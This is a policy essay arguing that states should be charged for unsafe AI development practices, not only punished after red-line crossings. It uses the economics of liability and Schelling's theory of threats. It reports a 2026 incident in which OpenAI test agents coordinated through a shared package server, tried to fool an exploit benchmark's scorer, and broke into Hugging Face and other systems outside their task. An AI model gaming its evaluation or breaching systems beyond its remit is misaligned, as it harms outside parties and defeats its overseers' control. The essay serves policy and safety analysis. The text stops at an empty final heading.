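# Punishing Unsafe AI Development Practices Instead of Punishing AI Crossings

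## AI crossings that no government chose, and what a state could be punished for

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is an agreed limit on what AI systems do or are allowed to do, and breaching it should bring consequences. In September 2025 an open letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree on such limits internationally by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The campaign gave examples of possible lines, reported by CoinGeek, without endorsing any particular one. One would keep AI systems from having the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents that can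 disrupt critical infrastructure. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a command line.

A crossing is an event in which an AI system does what a red line forbids. Some crossings follow from a government's decision, such as handing launch authority to a machine. Other governments can try to prevent that decision through deterrence by punishment, which means threatening a penalty beforehand so that the government weighs it against the gain and decides not to act. Crossings that no government chose are harder to deter. A dangerous cyber agent, for example, may escape during a test because its developer misjudged it, while the developer's government knew nothing of the test.

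The threat of punishment can prevent a crossing that no government chose only by leading a state to press its developers to take more care beforehand. Care means effort that takes money or time and makes a crossing less likely, such as testing, containment, monitoring or slower development.

Other states could therefore impose a crossing penalty, which punishes a state because a crossing happened, or a practice penalty, which punishes a state because AI development under its authority is unsafe, whether or not a crossing has happened. Both penalties fall on the state, even if a private company ran the system, because red lines of this kind are agreements between governments and a government can tell the companies on its territory how to work. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much the two penalties can differ.

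### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof.

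The fullest account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26 by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked through about 1,300 agent transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they call often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain.

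The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and without internet access. Many had tasks that no one could complete. ExploitGym's own developers estimate that 30 to 40% of targets cannot be opened through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks searched for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared server for installing software packages. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a method for producing the flag on any task. Their logged reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their later effort trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not contain this check. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues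 conclude that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task but joined it anyway.

The agents did limited harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they got code onto 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models.

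Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, accepted that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, but even without accepting his figure, one can class the episode as a near miss, an incident that did little harm but shows that a serious crossing was possible. Whether it was itself a crossing depends on where governments would have drawn the line. The campaign's example mentions critical infrastructure, and it is doubtful that a library of AI models qualifies.

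### The choices that came before

Wijk and colleagues did not judge OpenAI's precautions. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, none of which covered the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's response. They did report that the package server did not keep its users apart, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol. That commercial model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The rest were copies of an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

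The main source on the practices themselves is the developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. As early as late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what the team's observations meant. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought down the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it knew of and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new message board by July 8.

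OpenAI then missed the attack for about a week. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20.

OpenAI gives two estimates of the difference better practices would have made. In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This second estimate probably overstates the benefit, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight of the incident.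 Even if the true effects are much smaller, the estimates support the premise behind any penalty for unsafe practices, that ordinary decisions about containment and monitoring greatly affect the probability of a crossing.

OpenAI reduced the safeguards partly to find out what the models could do, which makes that decision harder to condemn than it looks. Testing a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about its ability to attack. Penalizing every test with reduced safeguards would discourage developers from taking care to find out how dangerous their models are. It would be more defensible to penalize running such a test on a poorly isolated network with nobody monitoring it.

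Taking care also requires money and time, so developers may take too little. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. It reports that these measures caused significant cost and delay to its research. OpenAI was not the only developer that had taken too little care. Axios notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing.

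### What each penalty would have attached to, and when

Suppose that a red line had banned AI agents from breaking into outsiders' computers, and that the United States had to answer to other governments for what OpenAI's agents did.

A crossing penalty could have applied on July 9 at the earliest, when the agents broke into the Modal customer's system. Nothing OpenAI did or neglected in May and June would have been grounds for one. Other governments could hardly have charged the United States with anything before July 21, because the world didn't know whose agents they were until OpenAI said so that day. It is also unclear what the American government would have done wrong on July 9. OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' acts, so the case against Washington would have had to rest on what it had required of the company beforehand.

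A practice penalty would have been based on those earlier facts. It would have applied to running agents in sandboxes (closed environments) that shared a server with a route to the internet, running powerful models unmonitored, leaving it unclear who must pass on a warning, and restarting the tests before anyone understood what had gone wrong. The United States would have been judged on whether its law required better practices or allowed these. The penalty could have begun in May, and it would have been just as large if the agents had never found a way into Hugging Face.

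A government could also end an unsafe practice. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the American government made such rules binding on all American developers, a penalty for unsafe practices would shrink, while a penalty already incurred for a crossing would stay the same.

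The weakness of penalizing unsafe practices is that outsiders have little information about them. Nearly all the lapses listed above became public because the agents attacked someone and an investigation followed. In June an outsider would have known about almost none of them. Penalizing practices before an incident therefore requires some form of inspection, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Punishment can also make developers less forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting their report, they worried it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in after a serious incident. The same worry applies to penalties for crossings, perhaps more strongly, since in this case the culprit identified itself.

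A lawsuit in California gives some idea of what an action against practices looks like inside one country. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and so became a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. The parallel is loose, because the defendant is a company and the suit followed an incident, but the alleged wrong is the way OpenAI works, and the remedy is meant to change that. Access to information is again in dispute. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office of more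 than 80 losses of control over agents in testing and then withheld the details. OpenAI replies that it has cooperated, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If OpenAI is right, there is less reason to sue one company and more reason to ask what governments require of all of them.

### The proposal, and where diplomacy stands

Under the proposal, states are penalized for the probability of a crossing, judged by the safety practices they require or tolerate, whether or not a crossing occurs. In its full form, this is a risk charge, meaning a practice penalty scaled to the estimated probability of a crossing times the harm it would do to others. Harm to the state itself is excluded because the state already has reasons to avoid it. If better practices halve the estimated probability and the possible harm stays the same, the charge also halves.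 A careful state that suffers a crossing still faces only the small charge its practices warrant, and a careless state faces the full charge even if it has been lucky enough to avoid one.

This proposal draws on the economics of harmful side effects, strategic thinking about threats, and regulatory regimes that penalize poor oversight. Recent writing on AI diplomacy partly overlaps with it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on which development practices raise the probability of dangerous capabilities. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes threatening trade restrictions, but to obtain a mutual slowdown rather than to charge for risk.

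Official diplomacy has so far been more cautious. On September 21, 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal initially backed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of the United States or China. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorization. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious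 safety incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds.

Much of this would supply the information needed to penalize unsafe development practices. However, the call sets no penalty for a state that fails to provide it. Its demand for testing before deployment would also have missed the research model mainly responsible for the damage in July, because OpenAI did not plan to deploy that model and the damage occurred during a test.

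## How a penalty on risk works as a tax

When a government lets its AI developers skimp on care, its own country keeps the savings, while much of the harm from a crossing may fall on people abroad. Economists call harm that an activity imposes on outsiders a negative externality. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic remedy, which is to tax the activity by the amount of harm it does to others, so that those who engage in it weigh that harm like any other expense. A factory that pays for every ton of soot has a reason to emit less. The harm from an AI crossing may never occur, so the risk charge taxes the chance of it.

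### The same incentive by two routes

Suppose a government is deciding how much care to require of its developers in the next round of AI development. That care costs *c*, and the probability of a crossing, *p*, falls as the government requires more care. A crossing would do harm *H* to other countries.

Under a crossing penalty of *F*, the government pays *F* with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *c* + *pF*. Under a risk charge, it pays *pH* for certain, so its cost is *c* + *pH*. If *F* equals *H*, the two costs are equal at every level of care, so a government concerned only with the average outcome will choose the same level under either. It will add care as long as another billion dollars of care removes more than a billion dollars of expected harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls the level at which it stops "efficient" because that level minimizes the sum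 of the cost of care and the expected harm.

The idea that an uncertain penalty can deter as well as a certain one comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), a reprint of a 1968 article, models offenders as comparing their expected gain from an offense with their expected loss, which is the probability of punishment times its size. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the probability, double the punishment and deter as many of them as before. *The Scope of Punishment*, by Garoupa and Obidzinski, finds that penalties on dangerous acts and penalties on the harm that follows also deter equally well when offenders are indifferent to risk.

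In a hypothetical example, one round of careful development costs $3 billion more than one round of lean development. The probability of a crossing is 0.2% with careful development and 2% with lean development. A crossing would do $500 billion of harm to other countries.

| | Careful | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of a crossing | 0.2% | 2% |
| Expected harm to others | 1 | 10 |
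| Government's expected cost with no penalty | 3 | 0 |
| With a risk charge | 4 | 10 |
| With a crossing penalty of 500 | 4 | 10 |
| With a crossing penalty of 100 | 3.2 | 2 |

With no penalty, the government saves 3 by choosing lean development but exposes other countries to 9 more in expected harm. A risk charge of 1 for careful development and 10 for lean development reverses the choice, because careful development now costs the government 4 and lean development costs it 10. A crossing penalty of 500 has the same effect.

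A smaller crossing penalty may have no effect. Careful development lowers the probability of being penalized by 1.8 percentage points, so it is worth its cost of 3 only if the penalty exceeds about 167. If other countries can impose at most 100, the threat adds only 1.8 to the expected cost of lean development relative to careful development, and the government still does better with lean development.

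The risk charge works only if it falls when developers take the care that the government requires. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, considers a tax on oil tankers that depends only on how much oil they carry. Shipowners then carry less oil, but they have no reason to train crews, install sonar or hire a pilot boat, because none of this lowers the tax. A flat levy on developers' computing power would have the same defect, as would an average charge set by assessors who cannot tell careful development from lean. In the example, the average charge is 5.5, which would bring the cost of careful development to 8.5 and that of lean development to 5.5. Lean development would still be cheaper by the full cost of care, as if there were no charge.

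### Where the equivalence breaks down

Becker noticed that catching offenders costs money, while threatening them with a larger punishment costs very little. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. The equivalent policy for red lines would be to send no inspectors and threaten ruin after a crossing. That policy fails if there is a limit to what others can take from the offender.

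Shavell worked out how such a limit affects the care that people and firms take. Someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so will take precautions as if the damage were $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in harm, because the utility can lose at most $100 million. In Shavell's model, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets. Lawyers call defendants who can't pay for all the harm they cause "judgment-proof."

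One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to someone who has more assets and can control the injurer, as when a firm is liable for what its employees do. Penalizing states for what their developers do is a remedy of this type. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a lawsuit for damages gives a company no reason to guard against the part of a harm that exceeds what the company is worth. A large state is worth far more, which makes penalizing it attractive. But other governments cannot seize a state's wealth as a court seizes a bankrupt's, and the penalties they can impose, such as withholding trade, may be much smaller than the harm. The cap of 100 in the example represents this limit on penalties.

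A risk charge stays under the cap much more easily than a crossing penalty. In the example the charge never exceeds 10, and others could get the same result with less. Careful development costs the government 4 including its charge, so others need only be able to impose slightly more than 4 on lean development, compared with 167 for a crossing penalty. Shavell makes the general point in a footnote, noting that an injurer can often pay a tax on expected harm in full even when it could not pay for the actual harm.

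A crossing penalty could be slightly smaller if it applied only to careless states. Shavell found that limited assets are less of a problem under negligence, the legal rule that makes injurers pay only if they took too little care, than under strict liability, which makes them pay regardless. Under negligence, injurers gain more from taking proper care because it removes the threat entirely. In the example, the careful government would no longer face its 0.2% chance of a penalty, and the penalty needed would fall from 167 to 150, which is still above 100. Other countries would still have to judge the state's practices after the crossing to find out how much care it had taken.

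Some crossings might leave nobody able to punish the state responsible. Governments might have collapsed, or that state might have become too strong. These crossings also do the most harm, so the problem is worse than their number suggests. Suppose nine crossings in ten do 50 of harm and the tenth does 4,550, for the same average of 500. If others can collect the full 50 after an ordinary crossing but nothing after the worst kind, lean development has an expected penalty of only 0.9, against expected harm of 10. Careful development would lower that penalty by about 0.8 but cost 3. Raising the penalty for the worst crossings would not help, because nobody could collect it. A risk charge can include these crossings because others collect it beforehand, while there is still someone to pay it and someone to collect it.

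Uncertainty about who caused a crossing weakens the threat in much the same way. If others can trace only half of all crossings to the responsible state, the penalty needed doubles to about 333. In principle, they could make up for missed cases by punishing proven ones harder, setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of proof. For harm of 500 and a 50% chance of proof, the penalty would be 1,000, ten times what others can impose in the example. Shavell considers the same correction for lawsuits and notes that the increased damages may also exceed what injurers own.

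The Hugging Face attack was easy to attribute because OpenAI traced it to its own agents and said so. Victims may often have less evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system and who never learns that AI was involved. Even when the system is known, several countries may have contributed to it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model whose weights anyone can download. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company may be liable in its own country, but the law has not settled what the American developer owes. A crossing penalty would raise the same question between their governments. With a practice penalty, each government answers for the development it oversees, so nobody has to trace a disaster back to a particular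 model.

A model that a careless developer trains this year might cause a crossing in five years, and the dispute over blame could last several more. This delay breaks the equivalence when the government deciding on care discounts the future more steeply than the victims do, or expects its successors to bear the penalty. Delay alone does not break it, because the harm is delayed too and its victims may also count later losses for less. A government that discounts by 10% a year values a penalty five years away at about 62% of its full amount, so it would take a threat of roughly 268 to make it choose careful development. A risk charge comes due while the people who chose the practices are still in office.

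Which penalty deters a government more depends on its attitude to risk. Many people would rather lose $10 for certain than take a 2% chance of losing $500, and a government with this preference will fear a crossing penalty more than the equivalent charge on risk. A crossing penalty below 167 might then be enough. A government that likes to gamble will fear the charge more. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States which found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. In his framework, this implies that offenders like to gamble, and that a certain penalty deters them more than an unlikely one of the same average size. But studies of crimes such as robbery and car theft are weak evidence about how governments behave. It is safer to infer only that the effect of a rare and huge penalty depends on a government's attitude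 to risk, which outsiders cannot observe and which may change at the next election.

A crossing penalty also deters in proportion to the government's own estimate of *p*. If ministers think that lean development has a 0.5% chance of a crossing when the true figure is 2%, then even a penalty of 500 makes careful development look worth only 1.5, half its cost. A risk charge uses the assessors' estimate instead, which is an improvement if the assessors are better informed, but they may well not be.

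### What crossing penalties do better

A major advantage of a crossing penalty is that nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. Shavell observes that a court only has to measure an oil spill to make the shipowner pay for it. To tax the shipowner correctly for the risk, the state would have to know the strength of the hull, the skill of the crew and the fishing grounds along the route, and much of this varies from ship to ship. The owner already knows these things and, if they expect to pay for any spill, will use that knowledge in every safety decision, including whether to take precautions that no official has thought of.

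Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between making people pay for harm and regulating their conduct beforehand. Liability has the advantage when those who run the risk know more about it than the authorities do, and it costs less to administer because the authorities act only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when injurers couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Donald Wittman had framed the problem in 1977 as a choice between monitoring inputs, such as speeding, and monitoring outputs, such as collisions, which depends largely on which is cheaper to observe.

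All four of Shavell's considerations apply strongly to AI development, but they conflict, which makes the choice hard. Developers know far more than any government about what their models do in testing, and inspecting them would be expensive, both of which favor liability. But the possible harm exceeds what anyone could pay, and the culprit might never be identified, which favors regulation. Shavell concludes that regulation should directly constrain, in important respects, activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Dangerous AI development resembles these activities more than the ordinary accidents he would leave mainly to the courts.

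The argument from superior knowledge is also somewhat weaker when the penalty falls on a state. OpenAI knew, or could have found out, that its test agents shared a server with a route to the internet, but the American government did not know this. A crossing penalty on the United States would make use of the company's knowledge only if the government passed the threat of a penalty on to developers, for example by making them liable at home for harm abroad. Otherwise the government would have to inspect developers itself, and the crossing penalty would lose much of its advantage. Some of the advantage would remain, because a national government is better placed to inspect developers than a group of foreign governments.

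There are other reasons to keep some penalty for the event itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue in favor of lawsuits that judges in many places are harder for an industry to win over than a single regulator. An international body that set risk charges would be an attractive target for lobbying by states and companies. Tran stresses that both the probability and the severity of many AI harms are unknown, so preventive rules will miss some of them and victims will need compensation afterward. A crossing penalty paid in money could provide that compensation. Risk charges could also go into a fund for victims, but a fund collecting 10 from each round of lean development would need fifty rounds to reach 500. At a probability of 2% per round, the first crossing would also take fifty rounds on average, but it might happen long before the fund reached that amount.

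Governments can combine safety regulation with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither instrument is always better and that using both is generally best, since regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) also treat regulation in advance and liability afterward as complements, because regulation can correct the faults of negligence liability. They find that a safety standard can be lower when combined with liability than when used alone.

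In the running example, a risk charge could be combined with a penalty after a crossing. If others can impose a penalty of 100, it covers a fifth of the harm, and the risk charge has to cover only the remaining 400. The charge is then 0.8 for careful development and 8 for lean development. Adding the expected crossing penalties of 0.2 and 2, and the cost of care, brings the totals back to 4 and 10. Errors in the estimate of *p* would matter a little less, because less of the incentive would depend on that estimate.

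Shavell goes further in his work on taxes, and argues that liability should apply in full, with a tax only to make up for what liability misses. His argument assumes that the tax cannot vary with precautions. A risk charge is supposed to vary with them, so the case for putting liability first weakens as assessors get better at judging practices. He also suggests that taxes suit air pollution, where a ton of a pollutant does similar harm whoever emits it and the source is hard to prove, while liability suits oil spills and crane accidents, where precautions differ greatly. Precautions against AI crossings also vary, as with oil spills, but in some cases the source of a crossing is uncertain, as with air pollution. Shavell notes in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* that governments have used corrective taxes mainly against pollution, so practice so far offers little encouragement for taxing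 accident risks.

### Charging for risk or forbidding it

Governments could penalize unsafe practices without charging for risk, by agreeing on a standard of care and fining any state that allowed its developers to fall below it. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984, summarized in the journal *Regulation* in 1985), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which is money paid for doing what the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what it forbids. The amount owed under a price rises gradually with the activity, while a sanction applies in full as soon as someone crosses the legal limit.

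Setting a price requires officials to measure the harm to outsiders, while setting a sanction requires them to know where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. Cooter recommends a sanction when officials know roughly what good conduct is but cannot measure the harm in particular cases, and a price when they can measure the harm but don't know what good conduct is.

In the running example, the standard would be careful development, and the sanction would be a fine on any state that allowed lean development. The fine only has to exceed 3, the amount a state saves by breaching the standard. Others can set it without knowing whether a crossing would cause harm of 500 or 5,000. They do need to know that the harm would exceed 167, because above that level careful development prevents more than 3 in expected harm, which makes the standard worth having. That is much easier to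 judge than the exact size of a disaster that has never happened.

Inspectors will not catch every breach, so the fine may have to be larger. If they catch half, the fine must exceed 6. A fine of 100, the maximum, deters lean development as long as inspectors have better than a 3% chance of detecting it and do not fine careful states by mistake. The fine can therefore work even when inspection is quite poor, whereas a crossing penalty of 100 fails.

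But a sanction gives a state no reason to do better than the standard, and it leaves the remaining risk uncharged. Careful development still imposes an expected harm of 1 on other countries. Suppose a government expects a benefit of 3.5 from the round of development. It will go ahead under a sanction, because it pays only the 3 for care, but not under a risk charge, which raises its cost to 4. Shavell makes the same objection to safety regulation, which leads people to follow the rules but can still leave them doing too much of a dangerous activity.

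A price has the opposite weakness, because a state can pay and carry on. If lean development brought a government an advantage worth more than 6, it would pay the charge of 10 and accept the risk. Race pressure could easily create such an advantage. An economist might approve if the charge reflects the full harm and the advantage is a gain to the world and not just a loss to a rival. Others will object that nobody should be able to buy the right to endanger strangers. Cooter accepts that some misconduct should not be for sale, and faults economists for overlooking this.

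Cooter's test of what officials know suggests sanctions for the clearest lapses. Evaluators can say with some confidence that a developer should not run agents trained to attack computers on a poorly isolated network with nobody watching, but they cannot estimate with similar confidence how much harm a swarm of such agents would do. Where no standard exists yet, as will happen with new techniques, a charge that rises with the estimated risk could still give states a reason to be careful. Cooter's work also explains why where a standard is set may matter more than the exact size of the fine. Once a fine is large enough to deter nearly everyone, raising it changes little, but nearly everyone will adjust to a change in the standard.

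### Collecting for catastrophes in smaller cases

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way for American courts to tie companies' penalties to actual events and still charge for disasters that nobody could pay for. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases where no court could enforce payment, because the company would be bankrupt, the legal system would have stopped working, or no one would be alive to sue. He would have courts collect for those cases in advance, whenever an AI system causes a smaller harm that points to the larger danger. The company would compensate its victims and also pay punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

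American law would have to change in several ways. Victims now generally have to prove that a developer was negligent, but Weil would hold developers strictly liable. Courts could do this by classifying the training of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives. Punitive damages are a bigger obstacle because they require malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that has not occurred. Judges could in theory relax both limits, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely. Legislation would also let developers know what to expect before the first case.

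Suppose that governments copied the scheme and applied it to states. Penalties after ordinary crossings would work poorly. In the example where nine crossings in ten do 50 of harm, other states would have to take about 556 after each of those to cover the full expected harm, but they can take only 100. Penalties for near misses would work better if near misses are common enough. Suppose they are twenty times as frequent as crossings, so that a round of lean development has a 40% chance of one and a round of careful development has a 4% chance. A penalty of 25 for each near miss then has an expected cost of 10 for lean development and 1 for careful development, the same as the risk charge, and each payment is well below the limit of 100.

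To run such a scheme, governments would have to agree beforehand that a state owes far more than the damage an incident caused. They would need a tribunal or claims body to decide which incidents count, and experts to estimate how much catastrophic risk each one reveals. For the Hugging Face incident, the penalty would have depended on how likely a similar failure was to end in disaster, and hardly at all on the cost of cleaning up 41 servers. States would also need a duty to report near misses and a reason to obey it, because a penalty of 25 would give them a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

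Another way to cheat is to eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes in reply to readers that companies might try this. In the example, a state might spend 1 on preventing embarrassing minor breaches and bring its near misses down to the careful level of 4%, while the chance of a crossing stayed at 2%. Its expected cost would be 2, half that of real care. Weil would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on whether the measures that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. Applying this test to a state would require a detailed understanding of its developers' safety measures, as a risk charge would.

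Weil also concedes that the scheme works poorly if decision-makers expect few warning shots, meaning smaller incidents before a catastrophe. A developer who believes the first serious failure will be the last has little to fear from damages in smaller cases. In that case, Weil recommends compulsory insurance, with required coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A company could then train or deploy a model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the company can afford. Similarly, states would be obliged to make their developers carry such insurance, for harm abroad as well as at home.

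An insurance premium is closely related to a risk charge. A fair premium for covering 500 of harm is 1 for careful development and 10 for lean development, and an insurer with its own money at stake has good reason to get the probabilities right. But no private insurer could cover the largest losses. Tran notes that states sometimes act as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents, and a government in that role for AI would be covering the risk that other governments want it to reduce. Insurers would also need access to the developers, because in Shavell's model compulsory full insurance leads to efficient care only if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, the insured party pays the same premium whatever it does and takes no care.

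## Schelling on threats and chance, and Lewis on punishment and luck

Charging a state $10 billion for a 2% chance of doing $500 billion of harm treats a small probability of disaster as if it were a small harm. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same substitution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) to explain how one nuclear power could coerce another by threatening a war that it would never choose to fight. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis adapted the title of one of Schelling's chapters and some of his reasoning to the puzzle of why courts punish a murderer so much more than someone who shoots at a victim and misses.

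### Making a threat smaller with chance

Schelling looks for the smallest threat that still works, because threats can fail. The threatener may misjudge what the other side cares about, or the message may not get through. If threats always worked, it would hardly matter that some were far too large, because nobody would have to carry them out.

Schelling uses a simple game in which a target can comply or defy, and a threatener can punish defiance, which hurts them both. The target gets 0 if it complies and 1 if it defies and goes unpunished. The threatener gets 1 if the target complies and 0 if defiance goes unpunished. Punishment leaves the target with −*X* and the threatener with −*Y*. The threatener commits to punishing defiance with probability π, so the target expects (1 − π) − π*X* from defying. Complying is better for the target when π exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). If *X* is 9, any probability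 above 10% is enough.

Now let *P* be the chance that the threat fails whatever its size. The threatener's expected payoff is then (1 − *P*) − *P*π*Y*. If *P* is 20% and *Y* is also 9, a threat of certain punishment is worth −1 to the threatener, which is worse than making no threat. A threat of an 11% chance of punishment is worth about 0.6, because it persuades the same targets and the threatener expects to lose much less when it fails.

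This result depends on an assumption that Schelling admits is rather special. It is as if burglars either stole for money and responded to the threat, or stole for fun and ignored any threat of that size. If burglars differ by degrees, each reduction in the threat leaves a few more of them undeterred. Governments probably differ by degrees in what they gain from lean development, so a charge barely high enough to deter a typical state would fail to deter others.

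Schelling also points out that threats don't always need chance. If the punishment is a fine or a number of days in prison, the threatener can threaten to impose a fraction π of the maximum with certainty, and the analysis is the same. Chance is useful when a punishment is too large and cannot be divided, like a grenade or a nuclear war. Payments and trade restrictions can be divided, so countries that want a milder threat against unsafe AI development can threaten a milder penalty.

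### Coercion with a shared risk

Reducing a threat to a probability can also make it believable. Some threats are believable without this. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that nobody imagined Churchill redoing the calculations before he said that the British would fight on the beaches. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is harder to believe, since carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Saying that one *may* retaliate is no better, because it admits that the choice is still open.

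Schelling's solution is for the threatener to leave part of the decision to chance. He imagines a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and, on an unlucky result, provokes total war. A state starts the box, demonstrates that it cannot stop it, and says that the box will run until the opponent meets its demands. The opponent can find this threat credible without believing that anyone would choose war, because it has just seen the state start a small risk of war. The risk must be low enough for the state to bear while it waits and high enough for the opponent to find it intolerable. At 1% a week, the chance of disaster over ten weeks is almost 10%.

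This kind of threat works only if the probability of disaster is small. A box that was certain to explode on the first day would destroy both sides before the opponent could comply. Schelling gives the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until a fatal accident is a real danger, and will slow down only when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat, because no speed would carry a moderate risk.

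Schelling thought that crises and limited wars worked somewhat like the box. False alarms, panic and misunderstandings can turn a small conflict into a large one even if both governments try to prevent it. He defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm, where anyone standing on it may slip.

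The political scientists Pauly and McDermott illustrate the theory with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's naval quarantine pressured the Soviet Union by creating a risk that someone would open fire. Meanwhile, a confused American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the danger.

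### What carries over to AI development

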